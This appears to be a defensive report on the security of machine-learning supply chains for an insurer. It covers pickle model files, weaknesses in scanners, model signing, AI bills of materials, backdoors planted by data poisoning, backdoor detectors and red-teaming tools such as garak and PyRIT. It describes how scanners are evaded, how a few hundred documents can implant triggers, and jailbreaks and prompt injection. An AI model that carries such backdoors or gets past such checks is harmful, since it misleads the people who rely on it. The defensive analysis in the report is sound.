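Hugging Face hosted about 2.67 million public model repositories in February 2026 (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning From the Best*). The share that contains pickle files depends heavily on which repositories are counted. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

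In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Their sample included models of any age, so comparing it with the later figure of 9% doesn't show how much pickle's share fell in about a year. Publishers of new models probably now mostly avoid pickle, while many older models that use it remain popular.

Download figures can overstate the problem. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise from 500 million to 2.1 billion monthly downloads for repositories with pickle models over the two years to March 2025. The figures come from Kellas and colleagues, whose sample grew from 2,296 to 16,661 repositories over that period. About 1.7 billion of the final 2.1 billion downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of these users may never have loaded the pickle file. The remaining 400 million or so are more worrying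 because they were from repositories that offered pickle but not safetensors.

Direct counts of safetensors files are older. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that 9,368 of 22,834 model files, or 41%, used the format. It classed the other 59% as unsafe, but these included ONNX and NumPy files as well as pickle files. Safetensors has since become the default for many leading models, according to *CryptoTensors*. Wu and colleagues found it slightly more common among the most-downloaded models than among less popular ones. The insurer's language model therefore probably comes as safetensors, but an older or more specialised model, such as one for photographs of cars, may still come as pickle.

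Pickle is still used partly because it saves almost anything without extra work and PyTorch users are used to it. Some other formats also leave out things that developers need. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, has its own JSON format, but its documentation recommends pickle when several machines share the training, because the JSON file omits some settings.

Converting old models also takes work. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), developers reported frequent errors, compatibility problems and doubts about whether the converted model still behaved like the original. Even after converting a model, publishers often keep the pickle file so that older software still works.

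Old formats also spread through reuse. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, many for unsafe loading, and found references to them in 5,040 code repositories. These counts overstate the danger somewhat, because the most referenced model is a test file and a reference doesn't prove that anyone loads the unsafe version. A clearer example is a flagged sentiment classifier that other people had fine-tuned into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. In the code that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, developers mostly left security to the framework's default settings and sometimes switched the safeguards off.

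If the insurer needs a model that exists only as pickle, it can convert the file itself, as long as the code defining the model comes from a trusted library. An engineer would load the file once on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network connection, save the weights as safetensors, and check that both versions give the same answers on a few hundred photographs. Malicious code in the original could still run on that machine and tamper with the weights, but the safetensors file couldn't carry the code to the insurer's server.

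## How well model-file scanners work

Converting a pickle file on an isolated machine takes an engineer's time, so it helps to know first which files are dangerous. A model scanner inspects a model file for unsafe content before anyone loads it. Of the five popular model hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face documents that it scans uploaded models. Several scanners are free to download, so the insurer can run one itself.

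### From a file to a verdict

Suppose the insurer's damage-recognition model comes only as a PyTorch file with pickle inside. Most scanners are static, which means that they examine the file without running it. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the file's format from its extension or its opening bytes.
2. Unpack the file and find the pickle instructions inside.
3. List the functions that those instructions would call.
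4. Compare the names with a list of forbidden or permitted functions.
5. Turn the findings into a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe".

A scanner can't always tell a model file's format from its extension. Ali and Case (2026) point out in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that a file ending in ".bin" may hold plain pickle, pickle inside a ZIP archive, or TorchScript, another PyTorch format. A scanner that doesn't support the file's format has no basis for a verdict, but it may still report the file as safe.

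Unpacking can fail because each framework has its own code for finding the pickle instructions in a file, and the scanner has to imitate that code. If the imitation is incomplete, the scanner may stop with an error or never reach the instructions that the framework would run. Qin and colleagues tested scanners on 685 pickle-based files from popular repositories, none of which had a valid scan result on Hugging Face. PickleScan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, completed 98.4% of the scans. ModelScan, an open-source tool from the security company Protect AI, completed 69.5%.

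A pickle file usually names each function it calls, so a scanner can collect the names by reading the instructions. But the function Python actually calls can depend on what earlier instructions did. Qin and colleagues built two malicious files that work this way, and ModelScan completed its scan of both without raising an alert.

The comparison step uses a denylist of forbidden functions, an allowlist of permitted ones, or both. ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, which misses any dangerous function its developers didn't think of. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist. By default, the list permits only a few built-in functions, so Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless files that Qin and colleagues tested it on.

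A list of function names also doesn't show how a file uses each function. Python's getattr, for example, fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but many YOLO models use it to rebuild the part that detects objects.

If a scanner has no separate label for a scan that didn't finish, it may report "no issue" for a file it couldn't read, and the insurer can't tell that file from a clean one.

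### The eBay benchmark

In *Beyond F1* (August 2026), Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay measured how often scanners return a verdict. They ran ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling on 170 files they had made for the test, which they grouped into 145 families so that renamed copies of one file would count only once. Of these families, 135 were labelled, 70 as malicious and 65 as benign. The other ten contained deliberately damaged files that had no correct answer.

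Besides precision, the share of alerts that are correct, the benchmark uses two measures:

- Recall is the share of malicious families that the scanner flagged, counting only those on which it gave a verdict.
- The decision rate is the share of the 135 labelled families on which the scanner gave a verdict.

| Scanner | Malicious families flagged (of 70) | Benign families flagged (of 65) | Labelled families without a verdict | Decision rate |
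|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 | 49.6% |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 | 81.5% |

ModelScan got all 67 of its verdicts right, so its precision and recall on those families were both 100%. But it gave no verdict on the other 68 labelled families, 48 of which were malicious. If missing verdicts count as misses, it caught 22 of 70 malicious families, or 31%. They should count as misses if the insurer loads files even when a scan doesn't finish, because the scanner hasn't protected the insurer from those files. If the insurer blocks them instead, none of the 48 malicious families gets through, but somebody has to deal with the 20 benign families that are also blocked.

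ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious families but also 60 of the 65 benign ones, so its precision was 54% (70 of 130 alerts). Flagging every file without examining it would have given a precision of 52%. Fickling flagged all 110 families on which it gave a verdict, so its verdicts did not help distinguish malicious families from benign ones.

Lan and colleagues suggest that a second scanner can serve as a fallback, because ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan failed to finish scanning. That result would be a weak reason to buy a second scanner, however, because ModelAudit also flagged all 20 benign families that ModelScan failed to finish.

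The false positives all occurred because the benign files contained custom code for rebuilding an object, which was harmless but used the same mechanism as an attack. Lan and colleagues distinguish between a file that can run code and a file that does something malicious, and they scored the scanners on whether they identified malicious files. A warning that a file can run code can still be useful. If the insurer forbids files from running their own code on the claims server, all of these warnings are correct, and an engineer can convert the file or ask the publisher for a safetensors version. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* similarly treats unknown custom operations in a model as a risk because they run third-party code.

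However, an insurer with such a policy could enforce most of it without a scanner by refusing pickle files. A scanner is more useful to an organisation that needs some pickle files and has to decide which to trust, and 60 false alarms in 65 benign families is a poor result for that purpose.

The corpus is also artificial. The team built every file, included only pickle and PyTorch formats, and made about half the labelled families malicious, a far higher share than on any hub. The results therefore compare three particular versions of the tools and don't predict how well they would work on real uploads. Something in the set-up may also have slowed ModelScan, which took a median of 14.3 seconds per file, compared with 2.3 seconds in Ali and Case's tests on real models.

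### Scanners on real models

Ali and Case tested the same three scanners and PickleScan on the 84 malicious and 252 benign files that Kellas and colleagues had collected to evaluate PickleBall. They also tested them on 41 malicious models that their own tool, ModelShield, had found among 105,000 uploads to Hugging Face in spring 2026.

| Scanner | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) | Caught among the 41 uploads |
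|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |

ModelScan did much better on the 84 malicious files than in the eBay benchmark, but it caught only 29% of the recent uploads. Ali and Case attribute the misses partly to functions missing from its denylist and partly to formats it can't read. An older test collection can make a scanner look better than it is, because the scanner's developers have had time to add the functions those files use.

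Fickling's score of 2 out of 84 is hard to reconcile with the result of another benchmark. Qin and colleagues tested it on 83 of the same 84 malicious files and nine others, and it missed only 1.2% of those it managed to scan. Ali and Case report that it crashed on some files and couldn't read PyTorch archives. The two teams probably ran the tool or treated its errors differently, so a published detection rate may be a poor guide to how well the insurer's own installation works.

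Malicious models are rare, so most alerts on a hub are false, as with the prompt-injection detectors. Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 models, and 565 triggered an alert from at least one. They checked these by hand and found that only eight were malicious, a precision of 1.4%. A hub would have to review about 70 alerts to find one malicious model. If the insurer downloads 20 models a year and the same share triggers an alert, an engineer will have only about one a year to investigate.

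Hugging Face's own pickle labels show a similar pattern. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 labelled pickle files from popular repositories, of which Hugging Face had marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used getattr. Because the sample included only popular repositories, it would have left out most malicious uploads, and the "unsafe" label may be right more often among obscure models. Users must decide for themselves whether to trust the third of the files marked "caution".

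Qin and colleagues try to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses each function. Their scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, and records what it finds. It then gives a language model the relevant part of that record and asks whether it looks like the normal rebuilding of a saved object. On 92 malicious and 959 benign files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged an average of seven benign ones. PickleScan also caught every malicious file it scanned, but it flagged 28.7% of the benign ones.

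DITTO's results depend on which language model it uses. With a small OpenAI model in place of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 for the other scanners. Prompt injection is also a risk, because the attacker writes part of the text that the language model reads. DITTO gave the right answer in the one such attack that Qin and colleagues describe, but one test is too few to rely on.

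### Hugging Face's "Safe" label

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether Hugging Face's scanners would catch attacks that used the flaws the team had found in Keras and Skops. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded the attack files several weeks after the flaws became public and did not disguise them. They also uploaded ordinary Keras models for comparison, some with a Lambda layer, which can hold Python code.

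Four scanners checked each upload: PickleScan, the general antivirus program ClamAV, and products from Protect AI and the software company JFrog. Hugging Face displayed the most severe verdict as the final label. ClamAV reported no issue with any file, and PickleScan classified every file as "not a pickle", so the table shows only the Protect AI and JFrog results.

| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
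|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the first Keras flaw | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Attack on the second Keras flaw | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Attack through Keras's old format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two attacks in Skops format | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Malicious pickle aimed at Skops | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras model with malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
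| Two Keras models with harmless Lambda layers | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two Keras models without Lambda layers | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The two malicious Skops files got the label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format, which Hugging Face itself created. Hugging Face's rule treated both "no issue" and "not a model" as a pass, though neither is evidence that a file is harmless. A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate.

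PickleScan failed on the malicious pickle because it relied on the file's extension. Lan and colleagues found no such weakness in ModelScan, ModelAudit or Fickling, whose verdicts stayed the same in all 15 renaming tests.

Using the most severe verdict helped with the first Keras attack, which only Protect AI caught. It also meant that one scanner's mistake was enough to mark a harmless model "Unsafe". JFrog reported malicious code in the harmless Lambda layers, which did nothing. JFrog claims that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from existing scanners on Hugging Face. The test is too small to refute that figure, but it shows that a harmless file can still get JFrog's most serious label.

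Many users seem to find the scans reassuring. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners.

Hugging Face has since added results from VirusTotal, which combines many malware scanners, according to Neowin's *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads* (October 2025). Cisco says ClamAV can now detect unsafe loading code in common model files such as .pt and .pkl. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* still listed Protect AI and JFrog alongside its own malware and pickle scans. These changes should help with pickle files, but they don't show that any of the scanners can now read Skops files. For an insurer that uses Skops, upgrading to the fixed version is safer than relying on the label.

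### How many models are malicious

According to *4M Models Scanned*, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by 1 April 2025. It had identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The number of models is more useful than the number of issues, because the flagged models have almost seven issues each on average.

Even that isn't a count of malicious models. Protect AI's *PAIT PKL 101* explains that one kind of suspicious finding means the file contains code that will run during loading, but the company hasn't conclusively found that code to be malicious. A YOLO model that uses getattr could easily fall into this kind of category. Protect AI was more explicit about what an earlier count measured, reporting that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models used functions that can run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*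 also acknowledges that code inside a model file is not always malicious.

Other studies allow a rough estimate of how many of the 51,700 models were malicious:

- In Ali and Case's sample of 10,000, eight of 565 flagged models were malicious. The same share of 51,700 would be about 730.
- ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploads. The same rate across 1.41 million repositories would give about 550.
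- According to Ali and Case, the earlier project that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face had analysed more than 705,000, which would give about 180.

These figures come from different periods and tools, and each tool misses some attacks, so the true number could be higher. They still suggest that roughly one flagged model in a hundred, perhaps fewer, was malicious. Many of those may have been researchers' demonstrations, since Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It was on Hugging Face for three days and was downloaded 108 times before ModelShield flagged it, and none of the hub's scanners had detected it.

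### Running the model in isolation

Attackers can test their files against the free scanners before publishing them. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) got malicious pickle files past all the leading scanners they tested. Digregorio and colleagues recommend treating scanners only as a first line of defence and suggest adding behavioural analysis, which means running the model and recording what it does.

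ModelShield loads a model in a separate process, feeds it made-up input such as a random image, and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Loading a single model can produce thousands of system calls, most of them from the framework, so ModelShield links each call to the loading or running step that caused it and compares the resulting sequences with 195 attack patterns. It raises an alert if the model reads a password file and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside address, but not if it only reads the file.

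ModelShield flagged none of the 252 benign files in the test collection, but it caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. According to Ali and Case, one of the 37 files it missed was mislabeled, four were broken, 23 ran without doing anything harmful (some only printed a message, for example), and nine needed Windows or software that the test machine didn't have. ModelShield caught 84% of the 56 files that could have done damage, and 93% after the researchers installed the missing software.

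The 41 models from Hugging Face can't show how much ModelShield misses, because ModelShield found them. The sample of 10,000 is a fairer test, and ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models that the static scanners had found there. It may also miss attacks that wait for a particular input or a later date, since these may do nothing during the analysis. Ali and Case therefore recommend using both kinds of scanner.

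The median analysis took 12.3 seconds, and 90% finished within 35.5 seconds. One copy of ModelShield can process nearly 4,900 models a day, so running it would probably be practical for a hub. The test set-up limited each file to 5 GB, which would exclude some large language models. Someone also has to maintain the environments the models run in. Ali and Case kept five, with different versions of the main frameworks, and still lacked some of the software their test files needed.

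The insurer could also keep a model in isolation permanently. Its damage-recognition model needs only a photograph and returns only an assessment, so it can run on a server with no internet connection, no stored passwords and no access to the claims database. Malicious code on that server would have little to steal and no easy way to send it out. Isolation doesn't depend on recognising the attack, but it can't stop a model with a backdoor in its weights from giving wrong answers. These scanners wouldn't catch that backdoor either, because they don't examine the weights.

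Isolation is more expensive for the claims assistant, which needs the claims database. The insurer would have to put the model on one server and the program that carries out its database requests on another, with a restricted connection between them. Engineers would then have to maintain two systems and copy software updates to the isolated server by hand.

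## Checking a model's origin and looking for hidden behaviour

Suppose the insurer now has both its language model and its damage-recognition model as safetensors files. Neither file can run code when it loads, but either model could still contain a backdoor. The insurer can check where each model came from and look for signs of a trigger in it.

### What a signature proves

If the publisher lists a model's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file) on its website, the insurer can compare it with the hash of its own download. Changing even one weight would change the hash. However, an intruder who can replace the model on that website can probably replace the hash too.

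A digital signature solves this problem, because only the holder of a private key can produce it, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a free tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explain that it works with models of any format and size. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the process goes roughly like this:

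1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
2. The publisher logs in to an ordinary online account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new key for a few minutes.
3. The software signs the manifest with this key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
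4. The insurer's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

For the last step, the insurer has to enter the identity it expects and the service that confirms that identity, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. An attacker can sign a backdoored model with their own account, and the signature will be valid. The insurer therefore needs to get the publisher's correct identity from a source other than the download page.

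If the check succeeds, the insurer knows that someone with access to the publisher's account signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. The check would expose a tampered copy on a model hub or, if the insurer's server repeats it every time it loads the model, on the server itself. But a valid signature doesn't show that the training data were clean. If an honest publisher unknowingly trained a backdoor into the model by using poisoned text, the files would still pass the check.

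OpenSSF (2025) says contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and other companies helped develop the signature format. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, says NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels the software "alpha", an early version, though developers sometimes forget to update such labels. These sources don't show how many published models are signed.

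### Statements about how a model was built

A publisher can also sign a provenance attestation, a statement of how it made the model. The statement gives the finished model's hash and can list the base model, the training program and the hashes of the data. In 2025, Google described signing datasets as a future goal for the project. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, says that support for signed provenance is a goal for future releases of the OpenSSF library.

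*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes two research tools that already go further. AIBoMGen produces a signed record during training, and Atlas uses protected areas of a processor that can provide evidence of which program they run. Without such hardware, the insurer has only the publisher's word that a signed statement is true. The hardware could let the insurer confirm that the publisher trained on a particular file, but someone would still have to check that file for poisoned data.

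The evidence also stops applying when somebody changes the model:

- Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. The insurer has to sign the new model itself and record the hashes of the base model and the claims data. If it stores its changes in a separate file, called an adapter, the original signature still covers the base model and only the adapter needs a new one.
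- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. The result matches none of the originals, and the insurer would need evidence about every one of them.
- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. The behaviour may hardly change, but the hash does. Strangers often upload quantised copies of well-known models, and the original publisher's signature can't vouch for these.

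The insurer is safer downloading the signed original and quantising it on its own server than trusting a stranger's copy. A backdoor already in the original may survive any of these changes, even though each of them invalidates the signature.

### The AI bill of materials

CycloneDX and SPDX are standard formats for listing the components of ordinary software, and both now have fields for models and datasets. Software can search these lists automatically. If researchers discover poisoned data in a public dataset, for example, an insurer could quickly find every model whose list includes that dataset.

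Erfan and colleagues measured how much of this information is available. They used a free OWASP tool to generate a CycloneDX file for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The table shows part of a possible entry for the insurer's damage-recognition model, and how often the generated files contained each field.

| Field | Sample entry | Share of files with the field |
|---|---|---|
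| name | car-damage-detector | 100% |
| version | 2.1 | 100% |
| description | Finds dents and scratches in photographs of cars | 99.99%, but only 0.22% had a meaningful description |
| licenses | Apache-2.0 | 73% |
| vcs (where to find the code) | Address of the publisher's code repository | 59% |
| datasets | Name of a public collection of car photographs | 39% |
| technicalLimitations | Not tested on photographs taken at night | 17% |
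| safetyRiskAssessment | May miss damage under dirt or snow | 10% |

The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but this overstates the files' usefulness because up to 20 points come from required fields, such as the format's name and the file's serial number, which every generated file had. About 61% of the files named no dataset, which matters more for security because a search for a poisoned dataset would miss those models.

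The tool may have caused some of the gaps. The fields for intended use and training information were empty in all 97,940 files, and it is hard to believe that no publisher had written anything on either subject. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect the results. They also generated the files themselves, so the study measures what publishers disclose, not how many organisations use AI bills of materials.

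A complete entry can still be false. In a draft proposal for an internet standard, Sharif points out that CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. Many of the highest-scoring files in the study belonged to redistributed or quantised versions of well-known models. An uploader can copy a model's documentation along with its weights, so good documentation is weak evidence of who made the file.

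### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A publisher's honesty gives less assurance if poisoning a model takes very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The larger models trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

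Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To test whether this worked, the team compared the model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The number of documents needed barely changed with model size, even though 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Researchers had previously tended to describe poisoning as a percentage of the data, which implies that attacking a larger model takes more documents.

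The backdoor made the model write gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could make a commercial model approve false claims.

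A smaller experiment is closer to the insurer's situation. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data that taught it to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. If the same holds for claims data, the insurer can't rely on thousands of genuine invoices to dilute the ones that a dishonest repair shop planted.

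### Classifying the weights

Since neither a signature nor a list of datasets rules out poisoning, researchers have tried to find backdoors in finished models. The largest test was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. NIST, one of several testing organisations, helped prepare collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

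Most of the results use AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

One approach is to train an ordinary classifier on models' weights. In a simple version, researchers collect models known to be clean or backdoored, subtract a reference model's weights from each, and keep the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the two groups. They then fit a formula that estimates how likely a new model is to have a backdoor. The method is fast and does not require running the model or knowing anything about the trigger.

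The method relies on the new model resembling those in the collection. In a TrojAI round on models that locate objects in images, it had an AUC of 0.96. In a later round on the same task, with more varied designs and training data, its AUC fell to 0.52, which is hardly better than guessing. The insurer would therefore need a large collection of clean and backdoored models similar to its own, which somebody would have to train. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis works less well as models get larger.

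Newer detectors look only at what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites two such methods for adapters. These might suit an insurer that trusts its base model but wants to use a stranger's adapter.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Another approach is to search for an input that makes the model misbehave. For an image model, the software adds the same small patch to several clean photographs and adjusts the patch's pixels step by step to make a chosen wrong answer more likely. If one small patch reliably produces that answer on many photographs, the model may have a backdoor. An engineer can then test the patch on new photographs, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability.

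ODSCAN, a tool of this kind for models that locate objects, had an AUC of 0.95 in the TrojAI round where the weight classifier scored 0.96. In the round where the classifier fell to 0.52, ODSCAN scored 0.93. It can scan a model in a few hundred seconds, while some older methods averaged 50 hours. ODSCAN assumes the trigger is a patch, which is reasonable for the insurer's damage-recognition model because a fraudster could easily put a sticker on a car.

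A clean model can appear tampered with in this test. Reese and colleagues report that models sometimes learn shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. Certain patches change some clean models' answers more than half the time. Such a weakness matters to the insurer, but it isn't evidence that the publisher or anyone else tampered with the model.

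Language models are harder to search, because software can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel. A vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. BAIT, the most successful language-model detector in TrojAI, looks for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. It gives the model ordinary prompts, each followed by a possible first token of that response, and flags the model if it tends to continue with the same text whatever the prompt. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

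BAIT depends on the attacker having chosen a fixed response. It could work well on a backdoor that makes the insurer's assistant write "Approve this claim in full", but it would probably miss one that makes the assistant judge claims more leniently and word each explanation differently.

BAIT and the best detectors from three other teams had perfect scores in their round of TrojAI. Reese and colleagues then tested the top four on backdoored models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. In the worst case, performance dropped to roughly chance, but the test included only 12 such models, and detectors in an earlier round on question answering lost little accuracy in a similar test. Still, an unreliable backdoor may be good enough for a fraudster who can submit several claims.

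### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for the trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. The scanner starts from the tendency of language models to memorise training text:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate turns in a chat. A backdoored model often responds with fragments of the examples that the attacker used to plant the backdoor.
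2. It searches these fragments for suspicious strings.
3. It checks how the model reacts to each string. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable.
4. It ranks the strings by how much they behave like triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would flag none of the 13 about 5.5% of the time (0.8^13).

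*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also tested the idea that backdoored models leak their triggers, with a much less encouraging result. The trigger was any prompt that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, whatever the wording. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling step, so the full scanner might do better. But a trigger defined by a theme or tone has no fixed string to leak, and an attacker who knew about the scanner could choose one to evade it.

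Microsoft also found that a damaged or partial trigger often works, which makes the search easier. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger activated its backdoors. However, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. How closely a phrase must match the trigger probably depends on how the attacker trains the model, so a scanning method can't rely on inexact matches.

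### Examining internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that uses them to estimate whether a trigger is present. In TrojAI, probes on language models had an average AUC of 0.998 when the attacker's response came immediately after the trigger in training. When the response could appear anywhere after the trigger, the average fell to 0.865.

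The researchers trained these probes on examples with and without the trigger, so they had to know what it was, which the insurer wouldn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more promising result, in which probes trained on generic pairs of prompts without the trigger detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. However, researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and a probe that works on them may not work on a real attacker's.

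Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the trigger was again already known. A TrojAI team trained an autoencoder without specifying what to look for and couldn't confirm that any feature represented the backdoor.

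One reason may be that a backdoor has no separate components to find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch language when given a trigger. It identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing a language normally. Depending on the model, about three to six heads were on both lists. Removing everything the backdoor uses could therefore damage the model's ordinary behaviour.

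### What the insurer can do itself

| Check | What it takes | Can the insurer do it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a publisher's signature | A signed model and the publisher's correct identity | Yes, if the publisher signs its models |
| Sign its own fine-tuned models and record what went into them | Free software and a fixed routine | Yes |
| Generate an AI bill of materials | The model's name on Hugging Face and a free tool | Yes, but many fields will be empty |
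| Look for poison in the training data | The data itself | Only for its own claims data |
| Search for a trigger or a fixed response | The weights, graphics chips and someone who can test the results | Only with specialist help |
| Classify the weights | Many clean and backdoored models of the same kind | Probably not |
| Monitor activations | Access to the running model, suitable examples and a specialist | Probably not |

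If the insurer rents a model from a cloud provider instead, it usually can't inspect the weights or activations. Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on such models. The BAIT paper reports tests on three models backdoored for the study through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so some checks may be possible without that access.

A backdoored model is also hard to repair. Reese and colleagues write that existing methods can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that they have removed it. The insurer's base model is free, so replacing it makes more sense than trying to clean it. The insurer would then have to repeat its fine-tuning. This is fairly easy if it has kept the claims data and the training program, and has checked that the data didn't cause the backdoor.

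## Testing a model for security weaknesses before release

A model from a trusted publisher may still obey an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter. Before release, the insurer can attack its own assistant and see what happens. Automated testing tools usually do this in four steps:

1. Generate attacks. Some tools use a fixed list of hostile prompts, while others have a second language model write new ones during the test.
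2. Send each prompt to the model, often several times because the answers vary.
3. Judge each response. The judge may be a simple search for phrases such as "I cannot help with that", or another language model.
4. Report the attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) found this design in all four tools it compared: garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval.

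### From image classifiers to language models

The earlier tools were libraries for attacking classifiers. CleverHans provides standard versions of evasion attacks. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains that test results aren't comparable without them, because a good score may not mean that the model is robust. IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which also began mostly with evasion. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* describes an added defence against poisoning, and ART now also covers model extraction and attacks that infer facts about the training data.

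Language models brought new attacks, such as the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. NVIDIA's garak runs a large set of ready-made attacks from the command line. According to *garak* (2024), the tool lets security staff with no machine-learning background test a model quickly. With Microsoft's PyRIT, which is more of a toolkit, the tester sets a goal, and an attacking model can pursue it over a whole conversation, changing its approach after each reply.

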